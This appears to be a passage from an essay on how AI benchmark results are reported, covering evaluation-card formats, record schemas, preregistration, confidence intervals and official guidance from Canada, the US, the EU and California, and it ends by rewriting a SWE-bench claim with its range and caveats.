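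Readers can choose between a research view and a plain-language summary. If a record lacks a setting, the research view names the missing field, such as "max_tokens". The summary instead displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," which a policymaker will understand much more easily.

But the sentence changes the caveat. For an ordinary test, the signal requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length, not the prompt. The warning would apparently appear on a record that has the full prompt but no temperature, and be absent from one that has both settings but no prompt. "Some settings needed to repeat this test are missing" would be accurate and just as plain.

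The summary for each benchmark also has a fixed entry called "Main caveat". This is a good idea because it makes someone decide which limitation matters most. In practice, a language model drafts the benchmark's documentation, and the automatic check covers factual accuracy but not whether the draft left out something more important. An accurate but minor caveat could therefore appear as the main one.

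### Records that other people can recalculate

Every Eval Ever, the schema behind *Evaluation Cards*, is a standard file format for test results. It has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, for whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and for whether a higher score is better. Unknown settings are recorded as missing, which matters because programs that run tests often fill in defaults, and these differ between programs. Nobody can overwrite a record once it is in the database, so corrections are visible as corrections and conflicting scores stay visible side by side.

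Batzner and colleagues also provide an optional second file with the prompt, answer and score for every question. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues had asked AI researchers to publish results in this form, because an average doesn't show where a system fails. Question-level results also let outsiders calculate uncertainty that the original evaluators left out, such as the interval for the gap between models A and B.

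Publishing the questions makes future models more likely to train on them. To compare two models, though, it would be enough to publish which question numbers each model got right, without revealing the questions.

By May 2026 the volunteer-run database held more than 200,000 results from about 22,000 models. This total is weak evidence that developers have adopted the format, because contributors and conversion programs can turn anyone's published scores into records.

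### Decisions made before the test

Preregistration means agreeing on the aims and methods of a study before collecting any data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a strict version for AI tests, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they set up the model for testing.

A registered plan shows readers which results should exist. If a company registered a plan to test ten versions of model A but published only the best version's results, readers would know to ask about the other nine.

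A plan can also specify how a score will be interpreted. In one of STREAM's examples, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. If the test has 48 questions and the model scores 55%, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 69%, so the plan should also state what happens when the interval includes the threshold.

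The network also recommends holding back some questions for the final score. Evaluators would explore with a handful, refine their prompts on 70% to 80%, and calculate the score only on the remaining 20% to 30%. This prevents them from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the questions they report. On a small test, it also makes the score much less precise. With only 50 of model A's 200 questions left, the interval around 84% widens from about ±5 points to ±10. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and that a large test can use a smaller share of its questions for tuning.

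Preregistration seems to be rare in public records. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to the preregistered plan, and it was empty for every benchmark in the audit. Some plans may exist without a public link, since STREAM accepts plans that developers register privately with a government institute.

Bean and colleagues' checklist for construct validity also applies mostly before testing. Its eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, measuring only that ability, and justifying the claim that the test measures it. These preserve uncertainty about what the test measures, which an interval around a score can't express. For example, a maths test written in difficult English may partly measure reading, so even an extremely precise score could be misleading about a model's maths ability.

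The network's July 2026 guidance repeats several of the checklist's items almost word for word, such as separating the parts of an ability and stating which aspects the test excludes. This shows that officials found the checklist useful, but not that evaluators follow it.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. Its guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, a score with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The guidance doesn't name its formula, but those limits match the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests.

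ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87 and says there may be no statistical reason to think either is better, because their intervals overlap. That is probably right with 100 questions, but overlap is too strict a test in general. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each model, the same 4-point gap would be statistically significant even though the intervals would still overlap slightly.

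Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, describe how far people checked any automatic grading, and explain where the results may not apply.

In the United States, NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results, and that adoption is voluntary. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy isn't a sufficient goal for an evaluation, and urged NIST to treat reliability as equally important. A model that gets the same 80% of questions right on every run is more predictable than one that gets a different 80% right each time, but both have the same average accuracy.

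Legal duties are less specific than this guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (roughly, that flaws in the test don't explain the result), external validity (that results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Internal validity would be hard to demonstrate without considering chance, but this requirement falls short of a duty to report an interval beside each score.

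California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't prescribe a statistical format, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break that rule by hiding a caveat that would have changed its risk rating, but almost certainly wouldn't by leaving error bars off a chart of coding scores.

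### Do readers decide better?

Most of the evidence on these formats is about whether reports contain certain information. Evidence about readers comes mainly from the interviews for *Evaluation Cards*. One policy specialist said the format was "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results, and another thought the time it saved was "huge".

These comments are encouraging, but the team recruited people through its own networks and told them that their answers would help develop the product. The paper also gives the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others. More importantly, readers can save time and still reach the wrong conclusion.

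The paper reports high agreement between the two people who coded its literature review, with values from 0.87 to 0.96 on scales where 1 is perfect. This supports the claim that the format reflects researchers' recommendations, but it isn't evidence of whether two readers of the same card would draw the same conclusion. The project plans more systematic user testing.

A good test would have buyers use either scores alone or one of these formats to choose between pairs of models, some of which differ only by chance and some of which really differ. The format would have to make buyers less confident about chance differences without making them ignore real ones. The experiments on official statistics give some reason to worry that it would instead make them distrust every score, since participants noticed that a number had a range but paid little attention to how wide it was.

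### Objections

Readers may learn to skip caveats that appear everywhere, which is a serious problem for automatic warnings. In *Evaluation Cards*, 202 of GPT-5's 213 results lack at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test, so a warning about missing settings would appear beside 95% of its scores, and readers couldn't use it to tell reliable results from unreliable ones.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid boilerplate by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the developers made the test. Specific questions probably get more informative answers, but readers may not read all 28 answers, so the summary's writer still has to pick out the one or two that matter.

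Cost is a fair objection to only some practices. Calculating an interval to reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions takes one line of arithmetic after the test. Five runs instead of one take about five times as much computing, and recruiting human experts for comparison can cost far more. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, so a small group can publish what it has. The network admits it doesn't yet know which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should put first. Reporting the interval, the number of questions and the settings used is a sensible place to start because it is free.

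STREAM lets developers withhold details that would help people build weapons or defeat safeguards, provided an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and vouches for the relevant point in the report. ISED similarly suggests different versions for the public, for trusted organisations and for the developer. When details are withheld, readers have to trust the outside body, whose judgement they can't check any more than they could the developer's.

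The last objection is that people will mistake a complete report for a good test. STREAM explicitly assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly flawed evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* avoids letter grades and pass marks for this reason. STREAM's points are easier to misuse, since a company could add them up and advertise the total. In that total, stating how long the safety team had to consider the results would count as much as giving an interval. McCaslin and colleagues' own rule is safer. They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

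Even when a test is bad, complete reporting lets outsiders find the flaw. They could see the weakness in o3's virology result because OpenAI had disclosed that it asked for a single answer.

### Rewriting a bare claim

None of these formats is short enough for an executive summary or a news story, where most people will meet the result. A writer can still keep the range, the conditions and the most important caveat in two sentences. Take the claim that the leading AI agent "resolves 79% of real software issues", based on SWE-bench Verified. A better version would be:

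> The leading agent's fixes passed the original tests for 79% of 500 selected bugs from open-source Python projects (95% interval 75% to 82%). Under stricter tests published in 2026, the pass rate fell to 62%, and leading models had memorised some of the published fixes, so the agent would probably do worse than 79% on new bugs.

This leaves out the agent's scaffold, which a buyer comparing two products would need but most readers wouldn't. It also leaves out the possibility that the stricter tests rejected some correct fixes. An editor with room for only one number besides the 79% should include the 62%, because the stricter tests changed the score by much more than the interval allows for.
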